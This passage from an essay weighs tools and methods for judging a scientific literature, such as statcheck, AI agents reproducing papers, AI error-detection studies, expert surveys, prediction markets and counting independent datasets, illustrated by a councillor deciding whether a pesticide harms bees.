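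Software already performs some narrow checks well. The program statcheck recalculates p-values from the other numbers reported in a psychology paper. Michèle Nuijten and colleagues, including its developers, found in *The Validity of the Tool "statcheck" in Discovering Statistical Reporting Inconsistencies* (2017) that it classified 96.2% to 99.9% of results correctly, depending on its settings. Statcheck can detect p-values that don't match the other reported numbers, but a forger can choose numbers that do match.

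AI agents have also become good at rerunning code. *CORE-Bench* (2024), by Zachary Siegel and colleagues, asked agents to reproduce results from 90 papers using the original code and data. The best agent completed 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 one of the benchmark's creators reported that, with the scores corrected by hand, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed 95% of them. The papers came from a site that helps authors make their code reproducible, so agents may do worse with the incomplete files that many authors share.

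Finding errors in a paper's reasoning is harder, and results vary greatly with the system and the test. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), by Guijin Son and colleagues, tested models on 83 papers with errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its warnings matched a known error. A person would have to check about 16 warnings to find one known error, although some of the other 15 might point to real errors that nobody had recorded.

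A newer system raised far fewer false alarms. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Federico Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as errors in formulas and tables. Human experts examined 316 of its warnings and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most of the mistakes were minor, so the two studies do not measure the same ability. A tool that reliably finds small errors, such as a wrong subscript, may still miss errors that make a paper's conclusion false.

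People reproducing a study also seem to catch problems that AI misses. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2025) assigned 288 researchers to teams that worked without AI, with AI, or mainly by directing an AI. The teams without AI found more major errors than either other group. The experiment used models that are now old, so it should be repeated with current ones.

Deryugina also expects authors to manipulate whichever review systems become influential, and thinks automated ones may at first be easier to manipulate than people. Checking tools would help the councillor most with claims that readers can recompute from the paper's own files, since the tools cannot confirm where field data came from.

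### Asking people and counting datasets

The councillor could avoid the problem by using a survey of toxicologists' opinions instead of counting papers. The survey method of Vickers and colleagues gives each scientist one vote, however many papers they have written.

Such a survey can be small. If 36 of 40 randomly chosen toxicologists say the pesticide harms bees at field doses, the share of the whole profession who would say so is probably between 77% and 96%. Adding 2,000 papers to the databases would not change that result unless it changed the toxicologists' minds. The estimate assumes that those who reply resemble those who don't, and that they give their own opinions instead of asking an LLM.

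Economists have had a standing panel of this kind since 2012. The University of Chicago's Clark Center regularly asks several dozen prominent economists whether they agree with a statement about policy, and publishes each person's name, answer and level of confidence. Publishing the names puts the experts' reputations at stake and lets readers check for conflicts of interest. But the organisers choose the panel's members, so readers have to trust that choice.

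Experts can also bet on results. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Anna Dreber and colleagues let psychologists trade on whether 44 published findings would replicate. For the 41 findings whose replications were finished in time, market prices predicted 71% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 58% for a survey of the same people before trading. A market needs an event that settles the bets, so it would suit the pesticide question only if somebody planned a new field trial.

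If the councillor has only the literature, she can count the independent datasets in it. Suppose her 200 papers that report harm use 24 datasets collected by 11 research groups, and the 10 that report no harm use 8 datasets from 7 groups. The ratio of harm to no harm is then 20 to 1 by paper, 3 to 1 by dataset and about 1.6 to 1 by research group. Counting groups may be too cautious, because one group can run several good trials, but it allows for a group repeating its own mistakes.

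AI could produce another thousand analyses of the same 32 datasets without changing these totals. Only new or invented data would increase them, so the count should include only datasets whose origin another person has confirmed. It also should not give a trial with 6 hives the same weight as one with 600, or repeat the mistake of tallying studies by whether their results were statistically significant. A meta-analysis avoids both problems.

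Medical reviewers already do much of this work. Cochrane instructs them in its handbook to group all reports of the same study and treat the study as the unit, and they can often match reports by registration number. Field trials on bees usually have no such number, so someone would have to read the methods sections of all 210 papers, which would take about 70 hours at 20 minutes each. That is too long for a councillor with a vote next week, but a public agency could do it once and publish the list for others facing the same decision.
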